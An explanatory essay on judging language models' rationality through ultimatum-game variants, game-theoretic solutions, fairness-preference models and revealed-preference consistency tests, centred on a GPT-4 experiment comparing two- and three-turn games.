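# Testing whether language models choose rationally by varying the games they play

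## Background: bargaining games and language models as players

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. People increasingly use these models to carry out tasks for them, some of which involve bargaining. It is hard to judge whether a model bargains rationally in an ordinary negotiation, because nobody can say exactly what the best move was. Economists have long used simpler games, in which the rules fit in a few lines and anyone who accepts certain assumptions about what the players want can derive the best move. One way to test a model is therefore to have it play such a game many times with varying offers, then repeat the test on a changed version of the game in which the rational choice is the same. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) carried out the clearest early test of this kind in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*,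 using a platform they named NegotiationArena.

### The ultimatum game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. To describe a game, a theorist lists the players, the moves available to each, the order of those moves, and the payoffs, which are the money or points each player receives at the end. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player would do at every point where they might have to move.

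The ultimatum game has two players and two moves. Suppose there are 10 units of money to divide. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units between 0 and 10, and the responder then accepts or rejects. If y is the amount offered, the payoffs are:

- if the responder accepts: 10 − y to the proposer, y to the responder;
- if the responder rejects: 0 to both.

The offer is an ultimatum because a rejection ends the game. Researchers sometimes use the name "ultimatum game" more loosely. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, let the players try again after a rejection, for up to five rounds, so a responder who turns down the first offer may still get a better one. The argument that follows is about the ordinary game, which has only one offer.

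A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because she gets nothing if she rejects it. She accepts an offer of 1 for the same reason she accepts an offer of 3. At an offer of 0 she gets nothing either way, so she is indifferent.

A dominant choice pays at least as much as any other, whatever the other player does, and sometimes pays more. A responder's strategy is a yes or a no for each of eleven possible offers, so there are 2,048 strategies. Accepting every offer and accepting every offer except 0 are the only two that never turn down money. Every other strategy rejects at least one positive offer, and the responder loses money if that offer is made. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-Like Decision Making*, therefore call acceptance the weakly dominant strategy, "weakly" because of the tie at 0.

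The proposer has no dominant choice, because his best offer depends on what the responder will accept. Offering 1 leaves him 9 if the responder takes anything positive, but nothing if the responder refuses anything below 4, in which case offering 4 would leave him 6. A low payoff may therefore only mean that he predicted the responder badly, which is a good reason to look at the responder when testing for rationality. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, list the assumptions behind the standard solution of a two-round bargaining game: both players know the rules, both are forward-looking and want only money, each knows this about the other, and the first player also knows that the second knows it. The responder to a single ultimatum needs only to know the rules and want the money.

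### Equilibrium and backward induction

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The ultimatum game has many. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything under 5 and the proposer offers exactly 5. If only the proposer changes his strategy, he gets nothing by offering less and keeps less by offering more. If only the responder changes hers, she still gets at most 5. So an equal split is an equilibrium, and the same reasoning works with 2 or 8 in place of 5. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that every possible division of the money is an equilibrium outcome.

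The equilibrium at 5, however, depends on the responder's plan to reject an offer of, say, 3. She loses nothing by this plan as long as nobody offers 3, but if somebody did, she would give up 3 units by carrying it out. Backward induction rules out such plans by solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming the best choice at each step.

The responder moves last in the 10-unit game and accepts any positive offer, which the proposer can foresee. Offering 1 therefore brings him 9 for certain. Offering 0 brings him 10 if she accepts, but she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. If he thinks she will accept 0 with probability q, his expected payoff from offering it is 10q, so he should offer 0 if q is above 0.9 and 1 if q is below 0.9.

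This is why statements of the solution differ slightly. Bianchi and colleagues give 1 unit as the rational offer. Kitadai and colleagues give 0, because their formula treats the sum as infinitely divisible, so there is no smallest positive amount to offer. Game theorists call an equilibrium that is consistent with this kind of reasoning subgame-perfect.

Backward induction takes more steps when a game has more rounds, because the best first offer depends on what would happen in the later ones. In a game that Falk works through, the players start with 100 pence. If the responder rejects the first offer, the pot shrinks to 25 pence and she makes the next offer. The original proposer would then accept a single penny, so she could keep 24. She will therefore accept anything above 24 in the first round, so the proposer should offer her 25.

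### What people do

Economists have known since the first experiment that people do not play the ultimatum game this way. In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had inexperienced subjects divide sums of 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk, the average offer was 37% of the sum, and the most common offer was an equal split, which 7 of 21 proposers made. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half, but responders were no more willing to accept low offers and rejected 5 of the 21.

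Later experiments, with more data, found much the same. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Rejections were rarer when the sum was larger and when the responder's share was larger. Güth and Kocher put typical offers at 40–50%. Responders almost always accept those, while acceptance falls towards zero for offers below 20%. In the 10-unit game, then, most people offer 4 or 5, and a proposer who made the textbook offer of 1 would usually get nothing. Given how responders behave, a proposer earns the most by offering around 4 or 5.

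Some responders reject offers even when real money is at stake. Falk cites an experiment with $100 at stake in which some turned down as much as $30. Offers and rejection rates also vary between societies, so there is no single human pattern to which a model could conform. In experiments Falk tabulates from small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera. The Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected 10 of 25.

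None of this shows that the responders are irrational, since a person may care about fairness as well as money. As van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, the axioms of game theory don't require players to be selfish.

Human studies also provide little evidence of how responders react to very low offers, because proposers seldom make them. In the studies that Falk combines, only 3.8% of the 875 offers, or about 33, were below about a fifth of the sum. Experimenters can collect more evidence by asking responders in advance for the smallest offer they would accept, or for an answer to each possible offer (the "strategy method"). However, the way they ask seems to affect the answers, since Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept offers under the strategy method.

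The wording of the instructions may well affect play too. When Binmore, Shaked and Sutton ran the 100-pence game in 1985, the most common first offer was 50 pence. They then had the responders play again as proposers, and the most common offer dropped to 25, the offer backward induction predicts. But their instructions had told subjects, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by simply maximising their winnings. Falk lists this as a problem with the result. The problem is more acute with language models, because a model has little to go on except its training and the text it is given.

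### How a language model takes part

The text that describes the game to the model is called the prompt. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, compares it to what a human subject reads on the screen in a laboratory. Many models take the prompt in two parts, a system message that sets the general situation and a user message that contains the particular request. Guo used the system message to tell GPT-4 that it would play a game of several rounds and should pretend to be a human with certain traits. The user message gave the payoffs, the history of play and the answer format. Kitadai and colleagues ordered their prompts similarly, first explaining the game, then describing the situation and the decision to make, and finally specifying the output format.

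The two teams' prompts differed in the goals they gave the model. Guo's prompts listed "payoff maximization" and "strategic thinking" among the player's traits, together with either fairness or selfishness. Kitadai and colleagues told the model that each of 100 coins would be worth $100 at the end, but did not instruct it to maximise profit. Rejecting an offer of 1 unit is therefore stronger evidence against a model's rationality under Guo's prompts, because only those prompts told it to maximise its payoff.

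The required format lets a program read the answer. Bianchi and colleagues had their models fill in labelled fields, including the player's goal, its reasoning, its acceptance or rejection, a message to the other player and any new proposal. A parser, a program that extracts and stores the contents of these fields, recorded the choice and passed on only what the opponent was supposed to see, keeping the reasoning private. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also separates binding offers from free text, so that neither a person nor a second model has to interpret what a player meant.

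Parsing can fail, and a move that is parsed correctly can still mislead researchers. Some of the games that Bianchi and colleagues ran broke down because GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude used the wrong labels. In another game, GPT-3.5 proposed to give 30 dollars in exchange for 10 from Claude 2.1, which had no money, and Claude accepted. The parser could read the acceptance, but it was worthless as evidence about rational choice because the model had lost track of the rules.

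The remaining piece is chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likelier tokens. In the simplest case, where the answer is a single token and only "accept" and "reject" are in play, a model that gives "accept" the probability p at temperature 1 will produce it at temperature T with probability

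p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

If p is 0.8, the model accepts 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at 0.7 and about 67% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always gives the more likely answer. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it also samples each word of the reasoning at random, so two runs that diverge early can end in opposite choices.

The same prompt can give different choices, so a single answer is weak evidence of how the model tends to behave. Experimenters therefore start afresh and ask again, but they differ widely in how often they do so. Bianchi and colleagues set the temperature at 0.7. Guo set it at 1 and ran 100 games for each pairing of traits. Kitadai and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and collected 1,000 independent decisions for nearly every combination of settings, while Yadav and colleagues ran each game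 10 times. The first three studies all used the same preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so their results are less independent than they might appear. Yadav and colleagues tested six models, including o3-mini, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

The test of rationality uses repeated trials, sweeps and matched variants. Repeated trials run the model afresh on the same prompt to estimate how often it accepts a given offer. A sweep presents every offer from 0 to 10, including the low amounts that human proposers rarely offer, and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed to find out whether acceptance depends on the amount. A matched variant changes one chosen feature of the game, where the correct response to the change is known in advance. This helps distinguish a model that works out its choice from the payoffs and rules from one that repeats the known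 answer to a famous game.

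## The ultimatum experiment with two and three turns

Bianchi and colleagues combined repeated trials, a sweep and a matched variant in one short experiment. They ran the ordinary ultimatum game with GPT-4, then added one turn and ran it again. They used a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and presented the work at a machine-learning conference in July 2024, so the results are dated, but the design is still worth knowing in detail.

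### The design

In both games, two players have 10 units to divide, and a turn is one move by one player. In the ordinary two-turn game, Player 1 makes an offer and Player 2 accepts or rejects it. In the three-turn version, Player 2 can reject the first offer and make a counteroffer, which Player 1 then accepts or rejects. If a player rejects an offer on the last turn, both get nothing.

The extra turn swaps the roles. Player 2 is the responder in the two-turn game, but in the three-turn game she makes the final offer and Player 1 responds to it.

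The experiment measures only the responder's answer. Bianchi and colleagues set the final offer themselves, at every whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 would have made few low offers on its own. In a longer version of the game, with $100 to divide, its opening proposals clustered around $50. NegotiationArena makes this kind of intervention easy because it saves each game in a form that researchers can reload, edit and run again.

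They ran 20 trials for each of the eleven amounts, or 220 decisions per game. For each amount i, they estimated the probability of acceptance, P̂(Accept | amount = i), as the number of acceptances divided by 20, so each estimate is a multiple of 0.05. Plotting the estimates against the offer gives one acceptance curve for each game.

GPT-4 played at a temperature of 0.7, with each reply limited to 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. This version of GPT-4 had no separate reasoning stage before its reply, so any reasoning it wrote out had to fit within that limit, along with its answer and the other labelled fields.

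Bianchi and colleagues do not report what Player 1 offered on the first turn of the three-turn game. They say they used GPT-4 for all phases of the experiment. If GPT-4 made that offer itself, it may well have offered about half and then received a counter-offer that left it with 1 or 2.

### Solving the two games

The two-turn game is the 10-unit game already solved, in which Player 1 offers 1 and keeps 9. The three-turn game can be solved by working backward from the last turn.

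- Turn 3: Player 1 faces a final offer of y units. Accepting brings y and rejecting brings 0, so Player 1 accepts anything from 1 upwards and is indifferent at 0.
- Turn 2: Player 2 can accept the first offer, x, and receive x. She can also turn it down and offer 1, which Player 1 will accept, leaving her with 9. She therefore turns down any x up to 8, is indifferent at 9, and accepts 10.
- Turn 1: If Player 1 offers 8 or less, Player 2 turns it down and Player 1 ends up with 1. If Player 1 offers 9, the result is also 1, whether Player 2 accepts or not. Offering all 10 leaves Player 1 with nothing.

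Player 2 should therefore keep 9, though, as in the ordinary game, she might try for all 10 if she were confident enough that Player 1 would accept 0. Player 1's opening offer makes no difference unless it gives everything away, because the pot stays at 10 after a rejection and Player 2 loses nothing by waiting. This is why Bianchi and colleagues say that only the last two turns matter. The first offer did matter in the 100-pence game that Falk works through, because the pot shrank after a rejection.

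The same reasoning covers longer games. If the pot never shrinks, whoever makes the last offer takes nearly everything, which is Player 1 when the number of turns is even and Player 2 when it is odd. The $100 version lasted up to eight turns, so Player 1 should have finished with $99. When GPT-4 played against itself, Player 1 averaged about $60. That is far from the solution, but it is hard to learn much from the average because it reflects many decisions by both players, and any of them could have been the mistake. The experiment with two and three turns isolates a single decision.

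That decision is also the easiest one in the game. Player 1 must look two moves ahead to choose the opening offer well, and Player 2 must look one move ahead to choose the counter-offer. Nothing follows the final responder's answer, so she only has to see that y is more than 0. Accepting is the dominant choice, and she can find it without backward induction or any view about whether the other player is rational. If she rejects the offer in the three-turn game, the reason therefore cannot be a failure to think several steps ahead, and she loses exactly the amount on offer.

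The player does have to know that the turn is the last one, because rejecting 2 units would be sensible if she expected to make another offer. Bianchi and colleagues found that all their models had some trouble with the rules, including the rule that a game ends once a player accepts. To reduce such mistakes in the ultimatum games, they had the models write down which turn they were on. GPT-4 could sometimes keep track of the deadline. In an example from a longer game, it accepted half the money, giving as one reason that by its fourth move it would have to accept or reject "without the power to negotiate further". This single example involved a generous offer, so it doesn't show what the model understood when it received a low offer on turn 3.

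### What GPT-4 did

In the two-turn game, GPT-4 accepted positive offers of every size at a rate of about 1.0, taking 1 unit out of 10 about as reliably as 5. This matches the textbook prediction for a rational player rather than how people play. GPT-4 also accepted offers above half. According to Yadav and colleagues, people often reject extremely generous offers because they can look manipulative or insincere.

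In the three-turn game, the curve changed drastically. GPT-4 accepted lower offers less often, although the rational response to each offer was the same as before.

| | Two-turn game | Three-turn game |
|---|---|---|
| Final offer made by | Player 1, on turn 1 | Player 2, on turn 2 |
| Final answer given by | Player 2, on turn 2 | Player 1, on turn 3 |
| Solution | Player 1 keeps 9 | Player 2 keeps 9 |
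| Rational answer to any positive final offer | accept | accept |
| GPT-4's acceptance of positive offers | about 1.0 throughout | lower for lower offers |

Bianchi and colleagues describe the three-turn curve in words and give its values only in a figure. Their text doesn't give the acceptance rate for any single offer in that game, or for an offer of 0 in either game. These rates matter for judging how bad GPT-4's choices were. A responder who refuses half of all offers of 1 gives up an average of 0.5 units per offer, while one who refuses half of all offers of 5 gives up 2.5. The second responder plays much worse, even though both curves would fall as the offer falls.

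Bianchi and colleagues give no confidence interval (a range of values that the data leave plausible) or statistical test for the difference between the curves, either in the text or in the figure's caption, so readers have to judge it from the plotted points. Elsewhere in the paper, they give intervals for the average payoffs from their contests between models. They also report a test for a finding about GPT-4 as a buyer. When the object was worth far more to GPT-4 than it had cost the seller, GPT-4 answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer.

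They also say that acceptance was "proportional to the degree of perceived fairness", and explain in brackets that it decreased with the amount offered. They did not measure perceived fairness, and the two descriptions agree only for offers up to half. An offer of 9 is worth more than an offer of 5 but is much less equal, so if GPT-4 had been judging how equal the split was, its acceptance should have dropped again above 5. It is safer to say that GPT-4 became less willing to accept as the amount fell.

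### What the prompt asked for

How much these rejections count against GPT-4 depends partly on the goal the prompt gave it. Bianchi and colleagues print a complete system prompt for only one of their games, a resource exchange in which two players trade goods called X and Y. That prompt says "More resources in general are always better" and states that no further rounds of trading will follow. If the ultimatum prompt included the first sentence, rejecting a positive offer would clearly violate the instructions. The second might help the responder see that rejection is final, or might confuse a player who still has turns to come. Bianchi and colleagues do not say whether the ultimatum prompt included either sentence. The project's code is public, and anyone who repeats the experiment should check the original wording there and print it with the results.

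The paper does list the players' goals for each game. In the resource exchange, both players are to maximise their total resources. In the game about selling an object, the seller is to maximise the price and the buyer to minimise it. In the ultimatum game, the goal for both players is "Negotiate a split", which is the only listed goal that does not involve maximising or minimising anything.

That entry describes the eight-turn game with $100, and the short games may have used a different goal. Suppose they used the same one. The models had to restate their goal in every message, and in the printed prompt this field comes just before the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4 would then have written that its aim was to negotiate a split just before deciding whether to take 2 units out of 10. The word "negotiate" may encourage a player to hold out for more. This goal still wouldn't justify a rejection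 on the last turn, because that produces no split. But it would weaken the claim that GPT-4 failed to do what it was told, since nobody had told it to get as much money as possible.

### Whether the result holds for later models

A limited search found no replication of the two-turn and three-turn comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the ultimatum game, but they have mostly varied other things. The closest match to the two-turn version is *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a one-round game with sums from 2 to 10 units. It repeated each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1, five times as many repetitions as Bianchi and colleagues ran for each offer. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested various models in both roles, and changed the size of the sum and whether the opponent was a human or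 an AI. They found that models behave differently from one another, but predictably given the sum and the types of player.

The game with several turns is also still in use. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation, Player RED starts with $100 and Player BLUE with nothing. Either player can make counter-offers, and both get zero if they run out of turns. This is close to the eight-turn game in NegotiationArena. Researchers could set the last offer themselves and vary it from low to high, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Until someone does so with current models, the three-turn curve is evidence about only one version of GPT-4.

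### The argument in six premises

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had learned the rational actions for the classic game but "does not fully generalize" them when the game changes. They present this as a short narrative and do not number their premises. Written out, the argument needs six:

1. Accepting any positive final offer is the rational choice in both games.
2. The two games differ only in ways that should not affect the responder's choice.
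3. The acceptance curves show what rule GPT-4 was following in each game.
4. Twenty trials per offer are enough to establish the shape of the curves.
5. GPT-4 accepted low offers in the classic game because it recalled the known answer, not because it worked the answer out.
6. GPT-4's reasoning traces are evidence that it did so.

The claim about rationality and the claim that the games match both come from the solution above, which assumes that the responder wants only money. The games match in that solution because both end with a choice between y and 0. But the extra turn also changes who answers the final offer and what happened before it, and a responder might care about either.

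Bianchi and colleagues infer a rule from the curves by comparing them with what a particular rule predicts. If GPT-4 had learned to "accept any offer with payoff greater than zero" and applied it generally, both curves should have been flat and close to 1. Only the two-turn curve was, and more than one rule could produce the same curve. Bianchi and colleagues don't justify their choice of 20 trials, which is few enough that chance alone could noticeably move a single point.

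The ultimatum game is famous, and Bianchi and colleagues think GPT-4 probably encountered it, along with analyses of it, during training. They therefore find it plausible that GPT-4 memorised the rule, though they didn't test this directly. The supporting evidence is that GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes referred to the ultimatum game by name. They don't say how many trials contained such a reference or whether GPT-4 chose differently in those trials, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the choice. In an appendix, they say that models rarely work out that they are playing something like the ultimatum game.

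In the appendix, Bianchi and colleagues also wonder whether the models draw on knowledge of how humans usually play, such as accepting a split of around 70–30. This complicates the argument, because a model reproducing human behaviour would refuse the 1 unit that a model reproducing the textbook theory would accept. Recall might then explain both curves, with the classic game prompting GPT-4 to reproduce the theory and the unfamiliar one prompting it to reproduce ordinary human bargaining. The experiment does not rule out this explanation, which differs from the one in which GPT-4 had learned a rule but failed to extend it.

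The first four premises support the claim that GPT-4's rational behaviour in one game did not carry over to another, and the two about recall explain why. Somebody who rejects that explanation can still accept the claim, and might instead think that GPT-4 lost track of which turn was the last. A concern for fairness would not explain both results. A responder who dislikes unequal splits has the same reason to refuse 2 units in both games, so this dislike would explain the three-turn curve but not the two-turn curve.

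The experiment could also reveal a failure more easily than a success. If both curves had been flat, GPT-4 might have been comparing payoffs each time, or it might have memorised a rule simple enough to work in both games. The three-turn version could not have shown which, because both methods give the same answer to every positive offer.

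## What makes a choice rational

The argument's first premise is that accepting any positive final offer is the rational choice in both games. Whether this is true depends on what "rational" means and what the player wants.

### Three standards

Under the strictest standard, payoff maximisation, a player is rational if she gets as much money for herself as she can. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 units fails this standard.

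Consistency is a more permissive standard than payoff maximisation. A player is rational by this standard if some stable ranking of outcomes fits all her choices, even if it ranks fairness above money. A responder who always rejects offers below 4 is consistent, although she does not maximise her payoff.

Equilibrium play also requires that each player choose the best reply to what they expect the others to do, and that those expectations be right. A proposer who offers 5 because he wrongly expects the responder to refuse anything less has chosen well given his belief, but the two players are not in equilibrium.

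A player can also follow the equilibrium strategy and earn fewer points than they could have. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beats scissors by 4 points to 0, any other win is 3 to 1, and a tie gives each player 2. In equilibrium, a player chooses paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This mixture earns an average of 2 points per round whatever the opponent does. That protects the player against a clever opponent, but they could earn more against a predictable one by playing differently.

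Zheng and colleagues then had people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 play against two bots that followed fixed rules. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats it. The other repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that loses to it. On average, people beat the first bot by 6.3 points and the second by 24.7, while the models beat the first by 14.6 but lost to the second by 15.6. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost to the second by 52.7. Claude 3.7 was the only model to finish ahead of both. The equilibrium mixture would have broken even on average, so most of the models would have done better against the second bot by ignoring its moves and playing that mixture.

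Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, object to measuring a model's rationality by equilibrium play, because equilibrium assumes that the players are perfectly rational, which is what the test is meant to determine. A model that departs from equilibrium may have reasoned badly, or it may have sensibly expected its opponent to make mistakes.

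The final responder in an ultimatum game avoids this problem because her best reply doesn't depend on any belief about the other player. The remaining dispute is whether rationality requires her to maximise her own payoff or only to be consistent.

### A responder who dislikes unequal splits

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) gives the best-known model of a player who cares about fairness. In this model, a player's utility is her own money minus a penalty, which is *a* for each unit she has less than the other player or *b* for each unit she has more.

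Suppose the proposer offers x out of 10, where x is below 5. The proposer keeps 10 − x, so the responder is behind by 10 − 2x. If she accepts, her utility is

x − a(10 − 2x).

If she rejects, both players get nothing. She has no money, but she isn't behind either, so her utility is 0. She should therefore accept when

x − a(10 − 2x) ≥ 0, which means x(1 + 2a) ≥ 10a, or x ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a).

With a = 1, the threshold is 10/3, or about 3.33. Accepting 2 would give her 2 − 6 = −4, so she does better by rejecting it. The threshold rises with a but never reaches 5:

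| Dislike of being behind (a) | Lowest acceptable offer | Whole-number offers above 0 that she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

When x is above 5, she is ahead by 2x − 10, and her utility from accepting is x − b(2x − 10). Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is less than 1. Since 2x − 10 is never more than x, the penalty is smaller than the money, and she accepts every offer above half. She also accepts an equal split, which carries no penalty. Her acceptance curve is therefore a single step, with rejections below the threshold and acceptances above it.

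The first premise is false for a player like this. Given her preferences, rejecting 2 is her best choice, and calling it irrational would only express disapproval of those preferences.

### What this means for the two games

The argument can still hold despite this. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, utility depends only on how much each player ends up with, and the final offer has the same consequences in both games that Bianchi and colleagues used. A responder with a given value of a therefore has the same threshold in both games.

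GPT-4 readily accepts 1 in the two-turn game, which would require a to be at most 1/8. But a responder with so little dislike of being behind would also accept 1 in the three-turn game, so no single value of a fits both curves.

The same reasoning covers every preference that depends only on final payoffs. A responder who is selfish or spiteful, or who cares about the total or about whoever gets least, should have the same curve in both games. This holds even if a varies from trial to trial. If a is above 1/3 in 40% of trials, for example, the responder accepts an offer of 2 in the other 60% in both games. So a real difference between the curves counts against all of these preferences.

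Bianchi and colleagues could therefore replace their first premise with the weaker premise that the rational answer to a given final offer is the same in both games. They would no longer have to assume that a rational player is selfish, but they would still have to assume that she doesn't care how the offer came about, an assumption some economists reject.

Matthew Rabin (1993), and later Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher (2006), developed theories in which players care about each other's intentions. A player judges how kind a move was, partly by comparing it with the other moves available, and will give up money to repay kindness or unkindness. Earlier moves can therefore affect how a player responds to the final offer. Suppose that in the three-turn game Player 1 opens by offering an equal split, and Player 2 turns it down and offers 2. Player 1 has received a mean offer in return for a generous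 one, whereas an offer of 2 in the two-turn game has no such history.

A simplified example shows how this could produce different curves. Suppose accepting an insulting offer hurts the responder's pride, and we measure that hurt in units of money. If the hurt is 0.5 in the two-turn game, she accepts 1. If it is 2.5 when the other player has just refused her equal split, she rejects 1 and 2 but accepts 3. She does what is best for her in both cases, and her preferences are the same.

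This explanation of GPT-4's choices is possible but not very natural. An opening offer of 1 is also unkind, since the proposer could have offered 5, and people usually reject such offers. The responder would have to take almost no offence at a mean opening offer but a lot at a mean counter-offer. The explanation also depends on Player 1's opening offer, which is unreported. If Player 1 had opened with 1, a counter-offer of 1 would look like fair retaliation. An experimenter could test the explanation by fixing the opening offer at 5 in half the trials and at 1 in the other half. If intentions matter, low counter-offers should be rejected more often after an opening offer of 5.

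### Whether any choice can count as rational

Once preferences can include fairness and intentions, it may seem that anything a player does will fit some preference, and that the consistency standard therefore rules nothing out.

This objection is correct for a single sweep of offers. A responder who accepts 1, rejects 2 and accepts 3 is behaving strangely, but she may simply rank the 9–1 and 7–3 splits above getting nothing and the 8–2 split below it. Each time, she chooses between a different split and both players getting nothing. She never chooses between two splits, so her choices can't contradict each other. A responder can only be inconsistent if she faces the same options again, as in the three-turn game, or if her menus overlap in some other way.

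Economists test overlapping menus with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It is easiest to explain with a shopper who spends her whole budget on two goods:

- When the prices are 1 and 2 and her budget is 12, she buys 2 of the first good and 5 of the second.
- When the prices are 2 and 1 and her budget is again 12, she buys 5 of the first good and 2 of the second.

In each situation, the bundle she bought in the other would have cost 9. So when she bought (2, 5), she could have had (5, 2) with 3 left to buy more. If she likes having more, she must prefer (2, 5) to (5, 2). But by the same reasoning, her other purchase shows she prefers (5, 2) to (2, 5). No ranking in which more is better fits both choices.

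GARP rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that appear only over a longer chain of choices. Suppose, in the notation of *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), that a person chooses bundle x_t at prices p_t and bundle x_s at prices p_s. Her choice of x_t reveals that she prefers it to x_s if she could have afforded x_s at the time (p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t). If she prefers x_t to x_s and x_s to a third bundle x_r, then she also prefers x_t to x_r. GARP requires that whenever she prefers x_t to x_s, directly or through a chain, x_t must cost at least as much as x_s at prices p_s.

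Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. Andrews points out that if the choices satisfy GARP, no further test of them could reject the claim that the player was maximising something. The theorem does not restrict what the player maximises, so a model could satisfy GARP while pursuing a terrible goal.

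Researchers usually report how badly choices violate GARP using Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1. Researchers calculate the index by counting a bundle as affordable in another situation only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget there, and finding the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's two bundles each cost 9 out of 12 in the other's situation, so her score is 0.75. A trader could exploit her inconsistency by buying each bundle for 9 where it is cheap and selling it to her for 12 where it is expensive, making 6 in total.

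A model's perfect score is weak evidence of rationality if random choosers would often pass the same test. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), the usual remedy is a comparison with random choice, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1962 work on consumers who chose at random from what they could afford. A player can also pass by following a trivial rule, such as always spending everything on the first good. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), which applies a GARP test to moral choices, takes random choice as the hypothesis to reject. Some models' answers in that study included explicit statements that they were choosing at random, and several models picked "Option 1" throughout.

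### Consistency tests on people and models

James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) used GARP to study generosity. They had people divide money between themselves and someone else, and varied how much it cost to give. Most of their subjects chose consistently, although many gave money away. So generous people can satisfy GARP, and a test of consistency doesn't have to count generosity as a mistake.

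Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave a similar test to GPT-3.5-Turbo and to 347 people. In each run, the model made 25 choices about how to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were two risky assets in one test, rewards now or in a month in another, meat and tomatoes in a third, and money for itself and for another player in the test of social preferences. Chen and colleagues ran each test 100 times. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most, which left the goal open.

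In the social test, 81 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP perfectly, and between 89 and 95 did in each of the other tests. A player was unlikely to satisfy GARP by chance, since 99.9% of simulated players who chose at random violated it. Because a model could still satisfy GARP by following a trivial rule, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model bought less of a good when its price rose, and it nearly always did.

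They then changed the wording. Instead of telling the model how many units one point would buy, they told it how many points one unit would cost. In a separate variation, they had it pick from 11 options instead of naming its own division. The average efficiency scores were:

| Test | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
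| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people and also less selfish. Chen and colleagues estimated that it put a weight of 0.512 on its own payoff, compared with 0.735 for people, where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 is equal concern for both players. GPT-3.5 therefore scored well on consistency but did not maximise its own payoff.

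The rewording left the available bundles unchanged, so it should have made no difference. Yet the social score fell below that of the shopper who contradicted herself. People also became less consistent, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have fallen back on common phrases such as "equal split" when the task was unfamiliar, though they did not test this. Because a model can look consistent when a problem comes in only one form, the ultimatum experiment and other tests like it are worth repeating in another form.

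GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models that were available in June 2026, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. Each prompt described two investments by their expected return and risk, and the model had to answer with a single letter. When one investment had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, all twelve models preferred it. Their preferences were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. On a transitivity index where 1 is perfect, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

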